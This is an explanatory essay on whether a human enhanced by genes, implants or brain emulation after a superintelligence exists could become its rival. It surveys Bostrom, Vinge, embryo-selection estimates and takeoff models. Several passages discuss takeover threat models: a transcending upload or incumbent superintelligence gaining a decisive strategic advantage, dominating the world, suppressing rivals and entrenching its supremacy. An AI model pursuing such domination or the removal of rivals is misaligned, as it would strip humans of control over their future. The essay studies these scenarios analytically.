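# Whether Human Enhancement After Superintelligence Would Create Rival Superintelligences

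## What is the question, and what does it take for granted?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every domain. Human enhancement is any change that raises a person's mental abilities, whether by genes, drugs, implants or running the mind on a computer. Writers on the future of intelligence have often treated machine intelligence and human enhancement as alternative ways to reach superintelligence. The question is whether a person who enhances herself after a machine has become superintelligent could become a second superintelligence, and whether the two would then compete.

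Suppose that eight years after the first superintelligence appears, a woman called Ruth uploads her mind to a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this procedure, also known as whole brain emulation, in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). Technicians scan slices of a brain, build a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, and run the map on a powerful enough computer, using models of how the parts behave. Ruth wakes up as software, with her memories and values intact. She then buys more computing power to run faster, adds memory, has parts of her mind redesigned, and continues to enhance herself. The first superintelligence, the incumbent, still exists while she does this.

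A rival is an agent with its own aims that is strong enough to change what the incumbent can achieve. For Ruth to become one, a human mind must be able to grow that far without breaking down. She must close the gap with an incumbent that had a head start and may still be improving. She needs computers, energy and a way to keep them. She must also want something the incumbent does not want, and the incumbent must neither stop her nor absorb her. She is absorbed if she ceases to be an independent power because the incumbent governs her, she comes to share its goals, she depends on its thinking, or the two minds merge. If any of these conditions fails, Ruth does not become a rival, though she may still be very intelligent.

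### Terms

In a mailing-list post, *FAQ* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that is far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, wisdom and social skills included. He left open what it runs on. One of his examples was "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry", so an enhanced human could qualify under this definition.

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarized for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. The EA Forum's entry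 *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must think at least as fast as a typical human. Ruth could aim for any of these, by raising her clock speed, copying herself or changing how her mind works, respectively.

Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others. The choice of form might still matter early on. Grace argued that a speed superintelligence can do nearly anything a comparable collective can, and at least as well, because the collective has to divide its tasks and communicate among its members. If so, a thousand copies of Ruth would be a weaker challenger than one Ruth running a thousand times faster.

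Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In his book, Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Its length affects how many rivals the first superintelligence has. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom contrasted a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar". A multipolar outcome is a world in which several independent powers persist and none dominates. If Ruth uploads into a world like that, she is one more competitor among many.

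The alternative usually begins with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such a lead is relative to the situation, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This matters for Ruth because an incumbent could have a decisive advantage over billions of ordinary people but lose it after they had undergone fifty years of enhancement, unless it had used the advantage in the meantime.

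Historical examples of a decisive advantage are disputed. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men. Others objected that much of their success was due to epidemics, hostages and local allies. The same reader proposed the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, so the destruction of a few cities would hardly have defeated it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that nuclear weapons were a decisive advantage and that superintelligence would be one in the same sense. Even if that is right, the United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world, so an incumbent could also hold a decisive advantage without acting on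 it.

An agent that does take the second step may end up as a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gave it two powers:

1. it can prevent every threat to "its own existence and supremacy", whether the threat comes from inside or from outside;
2. it can effectively control the major features of its domain, among which Bostrom counted taxation and the division of territory.

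If Ruth grows into a rival that the incumbent cannot stop, the incumbent lacks the first power and is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it was one before. By the same reasoning, Bostrom held that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an enhanced human could overthrow a singleton. The useful questions are whether the incumbent has the first power when people begin to enhance themselves, and whether it would use that power on someone like Ruth.

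A singleton, as Bostrom described it, could also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent Ruth with strange private projects could live in such an order for a very long time without being its rival. Bostrom even counted a world as a singleton if all sufficiently advanced minds in it had converged on the same fundamental values. In that world, Ruth and the incumbent would both be part of the single agency, and neither would need to have defeated the other.

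### Where the question comes from

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which minds greater than human ones drive events and old models of the future stop working. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) lists four ways this could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. People usually pictured the first. Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and thought they would very likely be much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

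He also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A human-equivalent mind that runs faster is only weakly superhuman. To show why strong superhumanity must involve more than speed, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. By that standard, if Ruth merely thinks faster, she has not yet matched a strongly superhuman incumbent.

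Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route to superintelligence, but by the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he had largely given up that hope. A reviewer had pointed out to him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added his own worry that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to see competition as deadly, so a wholly new creature might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This is an early version of the fear that enhanced humans would be dangerous. But Vinge was comparing routes to superintelligence, and he did not ask how an enhanced human would fare against a superintelligence that already existed.

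The Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, came closer in 2001. In March its president, Max More, circulated plans for a conference session called "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence?". More (2001), in *EXTRO-5*, explained the title with a question: "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?" He paired it with a session on whether people could constrain future AIs. The conference took place in San Jose from 15 to 17 June, and Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* gives the panel as Marc Stiegler, Anders Sandberg, Peter Voss and More. (The same page lists the panel under the 1999 conference too, probably by mistake, since More was still collecting names in 2001.)

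Chess offers a little evidence on whether humans working with computers can keep up with stronger machines. Vinge had wanted tournaments to admit human-computer teams. A reader of Grace's 2014 post reported one such match, in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with the older program Rybka (rated about 3050), lost 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish 5 (rated 3290). Naroditsky's judgement did not make up the gap of about 240 rating points, though four games are too few to settle much.

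The question centres on Bostrom's idea of a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind enhanced until it is superintelligent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described how one might take over the world. Software is easier to improve than a brain, since its owner can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its design. Past some point the upload is clever enough to work out its own next improvement, and each improved version is better at finding another, which starts a runaway process of self-improvement. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superintelligent while everyone else stays at a roughly human level. It could then invent whatever it needed and prevent others from uploading if it wished. Three years later, in the singleton paper, Bostrom named a transcending upload that achieves world domination as one possible singleton, and a friendly superintelligent machine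 as another.

Bostrom's 2002 scenario supposes that uploads come before human-level AI, and the upload's power comes from having no equal. Ruth shares her world with an existing superintelligence, which may have been improving itself since before she was scanned, through the same feedback loop that would improve her. That superintelligence could now do to her what Bostrom's upload could do to everyone else.

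### The assumptions

The question takes four things for granted, and none of them is trivial.

**The question assumes that people survive the takeoff.** Bostrom's 2002 paper includes, among the ways humanity could end, a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody would be left to enhance in a future like that. If people have survived, the incumbent superintelligence probably cares about them, answers to someone who does, or lacks the power to remove them. Ruth's prospects differ a good deal between these cases, but survival mostly rules out an incumbent that is both all-powerful and indifferent to people.

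**The technology exists.** This is perhaps the easiest assumption to accept once there is a superintelligence. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies, including human enhancement and uploading. Ruth's eight years may be longer than needed. But by the same reasoning, the incumbent may well have designed the process that turned Ruth into software and the computer she runs on.

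The question assumes that people may use enhancement freely, with no ban, rationing or ceiling. In a multipolar world, this could be true simply because nobody can enforce a ban. Under a singleton, it can be true only if the singleton allows it, since a singleton has the power to prevent internal threats.

**The enhanced person remains a separate agent with aims of her own.** Vinge gave reasons to doubt this assumption. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and he asked what happens to the self when parts of it can merge and multiply. He also wondered how much sympathy a mind that had grown great enough could have for the mind it once was. If minds no longer have clear boundaries, it is hard to say who is competing with whom. It is therefore safest to assume that Ruth is a separate agent when she uploads, and to leave open whether she remains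 one.

The upload can be a rival if it has aims and the means to pursue them, so the questions of whether it is conscious and whether it is really still Ruth can wait.

### Enhancing people before superintelligence

A better-known proposal puts human enhancement before superintelligence. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues for human intelligence amplification to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. He reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees it as a main way to avoid that outcome, provided the world first manages to delay artificial general intelligence, even if only precariously. The much smarter people would use the delay to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for humans.

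Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the reasoning on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that handing the alignment problem to an AI won't work, because an AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Another page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, calls humans "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and other humans can usually follow their reasoning.

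That plan involves no incumbent, and the people it enhances need only be better than today's researchers, which is a far lower bar than superintelligence. Its arguments also do not automatically apply here. tsvibt offers what he calls a three-line proof that raising human intelligence would probably lower the risk. Its premises are that making people less smart would not lower the risk and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one. The first premise is plausible while humans do all the work of making AI safe. Once a superintelligence can do that work, it is much less clear that more intelligent humans reduce the danger, and they might add to it. The claim about shared motives may be a good reason to expect Ruth to get on with other people, but it does not assure us that she would want what the incumbent wants.

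Another related worry, which Bostrom discusses in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, is that radically enhanced people might threaten ordinary humans, as Vinge's "sinister elite" might. Ruth could threaten her unenhanced neighbours without being able to rival the incumbent superintelligence.

As of December 2026, no publicly known AI system is fully superintelligent. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct. AI systems also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading AI laboratories. Vinge expected superintelligence to be easier to reach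 by amplifying humans than by building AI, but so far AI has made more progress.

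## Can a human being become superintelligent?

A human being could probably become superintelligent, but probably not in a living brain. Genetic selection might produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and implants might tie them closely to computers, but in both cases slow brain cells would still do the person's thinking. A mind running as software would escape that limit, but nobody has yet run a human mind this way, so this claim is a forecast.

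### Choosing and editing genes

The simplest genetic method is embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The couple then chooses the embryo with the best score for implantation.

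The expected gain is a simple product:

gain = lead × spread

The lead is how many standard deviations the best embryo should stand above the average of its batch. It depends only on batch size, and is 0.56 for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten and 3.24 for the best of a thousand. The spread is how much, in IQ points, siblings differ in the part of intelligence that the score can predict.

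Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known estimate of the IQ gain from embryo selection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They simulated ten million couples, using a standard deviation of 7.5 points. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they found an average gain of 11.5 points, or 1.54 standard deviations, with ten embryos. With a thousand embryos the gain is about 24 points, so a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles it.

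Later estimates are lower, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the spread. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting from ten embryos could add at most nine IQ points, and about three with the best polygenic score then available. Accounting for the embryos that real IVF patients lose reduced the estimated gain to less than one point. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time.

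*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives the lowest ceiling on IQ gains from embryo selection. It relies on a large sibling study in which common genetic variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ. Only half of genetic variation lies within families, so predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents has a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.14/2), or about four points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore gain about six points, which is less than the eight points by which a person's score typically changes between two IQ tests a month apart. This ceiling is probably nearer the truth than 11.5 points, because comparing siblings removes differences in parental income and ancestry that can make a polygenic score look more predictive than it is.

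Companies already sell this kind of embryo selection. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that declares a conflict of interest, the company Herasight estimates a gain of six points from choosing among five embryos. With a spread of four points, the expected gain should be less than five points. Either Herasight's score picks up genetic effects that the sibling study missed, or the estimate is too high. Clinical researchers remain cautious even about selecting against disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* found that embryos usually differed only modestly in breast cancer risk, and it did not support using such scores alone in everyday care.

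For the question of rivals, it hardly matters who is right. Even 11.5 points is only about the difference between a clerical and a professional job, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* puts it. Shulman and Bostrom themselves did not expect drastic effects from ordinary embryo selection within 50 years. They expected very large changes only if scientists learned to make sperm and eggs from stem cells, because that would allow iterated embryo selection:

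1. Test a batch of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains have piled up, then implant the best embryo.

Each round reshuffles the variants and creates new differences to select from, so repeated selection avoids the poor returns from ever larger batches. A dozen rounds would take about six years, compared with about three centuries for a dozen ordinary human generations. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggested that repeated selection might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to amplify human intelligence enough to affect whether the first advanced AI is safe. *SRG 4*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's 2014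 book, says that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

The IQs above 300 that some enthusiasts talk of have little meaning, because IQ is a ranking. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 80 billion, which is ten times the number of people alive, so there is nobody to rank higher scores against. Polygenic scores have a similar problem, since researchers build them from data on ordinary people. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that iterated selection can only use variants that the original donors carried, and that the effects of raising a trait by many standard deviations are unclear.

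Gene editing could add variants that no donor had. *Heritable polygenic editing* cites a prediction that editing many genes at once in human embryos will become feasible within three decades. The paper models diseases, not intelligence, and warns that a variant that lowers the risk of one disease can raise the risk of another. Editing for intelligence would also require knowing which variants raise IQ. Some variants predict high IQ only because people tend to inherit them along with the ones that raise it. Those variants are good enough for choosing between embryos, but editing them would not raise IQ.

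Suppose all of this works and produces a child well beyond John von Neumann, the mathematician people often name as the cleverest person of the twentieth century. One reader in the discussion under *SRG 4* thought this child would still not grow up to be superintelligent. A superintelligence must excel in practically every field, and someone three standard deviations above von Neumann could perhaps master any one field better than any human but would lack the time and memory to master them all. This seems right. Bostrom's 2014 book suggests that a well-organized society of such people might be collectively superintelligent, but that doesn't imply that any one member would be.

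The genetic route is also very slow. To produce such people in large numbers, scientists would need human eggs and sperm grown from stem cells (they have managed this in mice), artificial wombs and far better data on which variants matter. Money might not be the obstacle, since a trillion dollars would pay for ten million births at $100,000 each, roughly the present price of IVF with a surrogate mother. But if the technology takes 15 to 30 years to come into wide use, the whole route would take about 40 to 50 years, because the first children would then need 20 years to grow up and some years more to achieve anything. A separate problem is that these people might not want good things.

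Embryo selection could give Ruth a brilliant daughter, but it would not make Ruth herself more intelligent, because it works only by choosing among embryos.

### Connecting the brain to a computer

A brain-computer interface reads the electrical activity of neurons through electrodes, and software translates the signals into commands. Some experimental devices also send signals back by stimulating the brain. Surgeons can implant these devices in adults, so this route is at least open to Ruth.

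Existing brain-computer interfaces mostly restore lost abilities. In 2023 a Stanford University team enabled a woman who had lost her speech to a nerve disease to produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. By September 2025 twelve people with severe paralysis had implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Musk has spoken of eventually reaching "superhuman intelligence" this way, but Erler and Müller (2025) remark in *AI AS IA* that how this would happen is much less clear. They also list the risks of surgery, including infection, bleeding and brain damage. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has less to gain from taking them.

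*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues against the common assumption that the main limit on human thought is how fast information can enter and leave the head. It notes that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the visual system is very good at taking it in. The optic nerves carry roughly ten million bits a second, yet people read only about four words a second, so the delay comes after the information has arrived. To beat reading, an implant would have to correctly connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores those. Grace's summary adds that every brain represents concepts in its own way, so what works for one person would not work for another.

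There is also a more general limit. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, writes Φ_H for the processing capacity of the natural brain, and I_flow for the information that must pass between brain and machine if the person is to take a real part in a decision. The brain has to handle all of that traffic, so

I_flow ≤ Φ_H

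and a better machine does not raise Φ_H. The brain and the machine together can become as capable as the machine allows, but the part of the work that the person does has a ceiling. This is a simple model, and it assumes more than it proves, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. In the *SRG 4* discussion, a reader argued that a team of humans and ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Erler and Müller describe a common distinction that fits the case: a calculator gives its user the right answer without making her any better at arithmetic. With an implant, Ruth might command a superintelligence while her own mind stayed much as it was.

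Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. Nobody with the technology of 1908 could have built a cyborg horse to compete with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car, even with a head start of two to twenty years. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car, but argue that cars reach that speed first because building a fast machine is much easier than making an animal fast.

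This is a convincing argument against trying to win a race to superintelligence with implants. In Ruth's case, however, superintelligence already exists and its makers can help enhance humans, so she needs to know how capable an enhanced human could become. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a person could keep up with AI. They argue that if a person could download experiences and run ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

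### The limits of living tissue

The difference in speed comes from physics. The table's figures for switching and signals are from Bostrom's 2014 book, and those for size and power are round numbers.

| | Human brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | up to about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
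| Size | about 1.3 litres, inside a skull | as large as a building |
| Power | about 20 watts | 100 million watts or more in a large data centre |

Transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can travel 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals. But a neuron firing once does much more than a transistor switching once, and about 86 billion neurons work at the same time, so a computer does not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. The brain is also very energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts, but a person cannot choose to give it more power. A data centre drawing 100 million watts uses as much power as five million brains, and its operator can add more by building another.

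Some people think biology could go much further than this suggests, the most ambitious being the philosopher David Pearce. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he imagines adults who edit their own genes to become cleverer, then use the added intelligence to make better edits. They would also grow new neurons, reshape their skulls to hold larger brains, and use chips and specially designed drugs.

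Unlike embryo selection, this doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up. Pearce thought that genetic change through successive generations would take hundreds or thousands of years. But he acknowledges the difficulties. When scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person could add another gene to dull the pain, but he admits that the complications multiply as the changes do. The feedback loop would also be slow, since he expects proper trials in long-lived humans to take decades.

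Pearce also argues that brains may not be slow. He calls the claim that computers are faster a philosophical assumption. He proposes that a brain uses quantum effects to bind colours, shapes and movements into a single experience billions of times a second, and that ordinary computers can't do this. He says this view is not mainstream, and he cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that such quantum states would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second in a warm brain.

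Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, a rival needs only aims and the means to pursue them. His claim matters to rivalry only if a machine without unified experience cannot perceive and act well in the world. Driverless taxis now navigate city traffic on ordinary chips, which is strong evidence that such a machine can. If quantum effects do help, a superintelligence could presumably build devices that use them.

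Kitamura proposes a different method: connecting a person's brain to brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He says there is effectively no upper limit to the capacity this could add, given advanced enough engineering and enough resources. He prefers a hybrid of organoids and a computer interface, because he expects large organoids to endanger the person's sense of identity.

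The model assumes that there is no limit but does not demonstrate this. It also assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, which makes the proposal easy to test. If AI reaches the human level and then doubles in ability ten times, a person would need another 1,023 brains' worth of tissue to keep up by adding tissue alone. That is about 1,300 litres of living tissue, which needs a blood supply and 20 kilowatts of power. A cube of it would be 1.1 metres on each side, and even the fastest nerve fibres would take nine milliseconds to carry a signal across, compared with about one in an ordinary head. Ten more doublings would require a million brains' worth.

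More brain tissue might not help much. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, so how a brain is organized must matter a great deal. If nearly all the thinking happened in the new tissue, the original brain would be in the same position as a brain attached to a powerful computer.

### Running the mind as software

Whole brain emulation removes these limits because it keeps the brain's organization but replaces its tissue. The mind is then a program that its owner can speed up, copy and edit.

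The easiest of these is to run it faster, which takes better hardware but no new understanding of how the mind works. At a thousand times normal speed, Ruth could do ten years of study in less than four days. Added memory would let her keep what she learned. The extra time and memory together answer the objection about von Neumann's cleverer successor, who had too little of either to master every field.

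Copying is almost as easy. Bostrom observed in his 2009 essay that each copy of a machine mind can start with everything its predecessors knew. A human expert takes decades to train and then dies, but Ruth could train once and copy herself a thousand times. The copies would be less useful than one Ruth running a thousand times faster, for the reasons Grace gave, but she could both copy herself and run faster.

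If Ruth had only speed and copies, she might be superintelligent only in the weak sense Vinge described, like a dog that thinks very fast but still thinks like a dog. To improve the quality of her thinking, she has to edit her own mind. She could copy herself, change one thing in the copy, give it a hard problem and keep the change if it did better. Testing a genetic change this way takes 20 years, but a fast emulation could test an edit in an afternoon. These experiments would raise an ugly ethical problem, because every failed copy might be a person. Bostrom thought that better mental architecture and learning methods, though harder to predict, might matter more than speed or memory.

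Evolution gives some reason to think that editing could take a human mind that far. Human brains have much the same plan as chimpanzee brains but are about three times as large. Trained chimpanzees can add small numbers, but none has ever learned algebra. It would be a strange coincidence if the first brain able to build a civilization were also the best that the plan allows. But nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane under such treatment. No one has lived much longer than 120 years, and at a thousand times normal speed Ruth would experience that many years in about six weeks. She could keep backups and restore an earlier version if something went wrong, which makes a breakdown less dangerous for her than for someone with a damaged brain, but every version might break down at about the same point.

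At the pace of research so far, emulation is a long way off. The first step is a map of every neuron and connection, and scientists have complete maps only of very small brains:

- Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986.
- In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.
- In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, containing about 200,000 cells.

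A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and more than a million times the volume of that piece of mouse brain. As of 2025, nobody had mapped a whole mammal brain in such detail.

Emulating a mind would also take more than a map of the brain's wiring, which shows which neurons connect but much less about how strongly they affect each other or how the connections change with learning. Researchers have had the worm's wiring map for about 40 years, but by 2025 they still could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it. In 2024, however, a simple computer model built on the fly's map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Nobody knows how much detail or computing power a human emulation would need. The first one might well run more slowly than the person it came from.

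Even so, Bostrom thought in 2009 that brain-based approaches were more certain to succeed eventually than other routes to machine intelligence, because scientists can take apart, piece by piece, something that already works. He also thought another approach might well succeed sooner.

### What changes once a superintelligence can help

Each route takes time partly because it requires research, which a superintelligence could shorten a great deal. The rest of the delay comes from waiting for living things to grow, heal and learn, and more intelligence would speed that up much less.

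The genetic timetable allows 15 to 30 years for research and 20 for childhood. Even if the incumbent had a perfect genome ready on its first day, the oldest enhanced child would be seven when Ruth uploads eight years later. The incumbent might find a way to make children mature faster, but few parents would want that, and the adult's nerve fibres would still carry signals at 120 metres a second.

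Brain-computer interfaces would improve more. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that an implant able to make someone superintelligent would be as hard to design as human-level AI. That was a good reason not to expect such an implant before AI, but the difficulty wouldn't stop a designer that was already superintelligent. The existing superintelligence could learn how Ruth's brain stores knowledge and perhaps write new skills into it, so that she became a brilliant surgeon in a week. But her brain would still have limits, and the machine would do any work beyond them.

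Emulation gains the most from the incumbent's help because it needs scanners, computers and models of neurons, and doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up. Some delay is still likely, since the incumbent would have to build the scanners and test its models against living brains, which it can't speed up. A superintelligence that wanted to do it could plausibly finish in eight years, but that is only a guess.

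An incumbent superintelligence that understood brains well enough to rebuild one thoroughly in living tissue would probably also know enough to run one as software. Purely biological enhancement would then appeal mainly to people who refuse to upload, perhaps because they doubt that the upload would be them. They could still become far cleverer than anyone alive today, but their brains would run on 20 watts, and they would be competing with minds that could gain computing power by adding data centres.

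## Could people who start later catch up with an existing superintelligence?

Once Ruth runs as software she can improve herself, but the incumbent has been improving itself for eight years. Whether she can catch up depends less on the length of that head start than on whether growth gets easier or harder as a mind improves, and whether it eventually stops.

### How a head start grows or shrinks

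Bostrom's 2014 book describes the speed of a takeoff with a short formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. From then on, a more intelligent system improves faster, unless recalcitrance rises enough to cancel the benefit.

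A simple model shows what this means for a latecomer. Write I for a mind's capability, and suppose that the mind does all its own research, so that optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance also depends only on I, one equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p combines the two halves of Bostrom's formula. The exponent is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, 0.5 if it rises with the square root of I, and 2 if each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

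In this example, two minds follow the same equation with k = 1. Both start at a capability of 1, but the follower starts half a time unit later. The unit could be a week or a decade. The last two columns show the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Exponent p | Leader's capability at time t | Ratio when the follower starts | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | about 1.09 at t = 10 |
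| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 1.65 at all times |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 6 at t = 0.9, about 51 at t = 0.99 |

In all three rows the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly half a time unit later, but the amount of growth in that half unit differs. With an exponent of 0.5, the leader's percentage growth has slowed so much by t = 10 that its last half unit of work added only 9% to its capability. With an exponent of 2, half a unit of work multiplies the leader's capability by 51 just before t = 1. At t = 1 the equation gives the leader infinite capability, which no real mind could reach.

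The ratio alone can mislead, because the absolute gap can grow while the ratio falls. With an exponent of 0.5, the leader has 36 units of capability at t = 10 and the follower has about 33, so the gap has grown from about 0.6 to 2.9. Intelligence also has no natural unit, and choosing a different unit would change the exponent. The model is useful for showing how a lead behaves, but a ratio of 51 does not mean that the leader is 51 times as clever in any ordinary sense.

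A follower can overtake the leader by growing faster. If the follower starts half a unit late with a k of 1.25 and the leader's k is 1, the formula has them drawing level at t = 2.5 for any exponent. With an exponent of 2, however, the leader's capability becomes infinite at t = 1, so the follower would need a k of more than 2 to catch up before then. With an exponent of 1, a mind that starts at the same time as the leader but has half its k is behind by a factor of 148 at t = 10, a far larger gap than a half-unit delay causes.

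### What a ceiling does

Suppose next that no mind can exceed a capability of 100. With an exponent of 2, the leader reaches this ceiling at t = 0.99, when the follower is at about 2. The leader then stops improving while the follower keeps accelerating. She reaches 10 at t = 1.4 and 100 at t = 1.49, so the ratio of their capabilities falls from 51 to 1 in half a time unit.

With the other exponents, the follower also catches up at the ceiling, but later. With an exponent of 1, the leader reaches the ceiling at about t = 4.6 and the follower at about 5.1. With an exponent of 0.5, they reach it at 18 and 18.5. A real ceiling would probably slow growth gradually, so the last part of the gap would close more slowly, but it would still close.

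Under the model's assumptions, an explosive takeoff therefore gives the leader an enormous advantage that lasts about as long as its original head start. Even if that is only half a time unit, a leader that is 51 times as capable as the follower may be able to make its position permanent before the advantage ends. The follower catches up only if the leader doesn't interfere, which is a separate question from whether she could catch up if left alone.

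To catch up, Ruth also needs the same ceiling as the incumbent. She might refuse changes that would make her stop being Ruth, and if that lowers her ceiling to 50 while the incumbent's is 100, the incumbent stays twice as capable forever. Her ceiling could also be lower because she has fewer computers.

### How fast could a takeoff be?

The model doesn't specify the exponent, the distance to the ceiling or the length of a time unit. Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the most careful attempt to estimate these for AI in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power constant and simulate one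 feedback loop, in which better software gives more and better AI researchers, who write better software.

Four numbers drive the simulation:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research: how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
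| How many times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

After the initial jump, progress speeds up if the second parameter is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of about 1.4 from computer vision, a branch of AI that interprets images. They raised this to about 4 because better algorithms also produce cleverer researchers and because improvements can come from outside training. Then they lowered it to 1.2, mainly because computing power is fixed in their scenario and because researchers will have found the easy improvements first. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they raise the estimate about threefold and then lower it about threefold, and the result is very close to 1. It makes sense, then, that they give acceleration only about a 60% chance.

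They sampled many combinations of these numbers and estimated a probability of about 60% that the feedback loop would squeeze at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20% that it would squeeze in ten years of progress. For the same progress in four months, the probabilities are 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, an early language model that could just about write a coherent paragraph, to the first ChatGPT.

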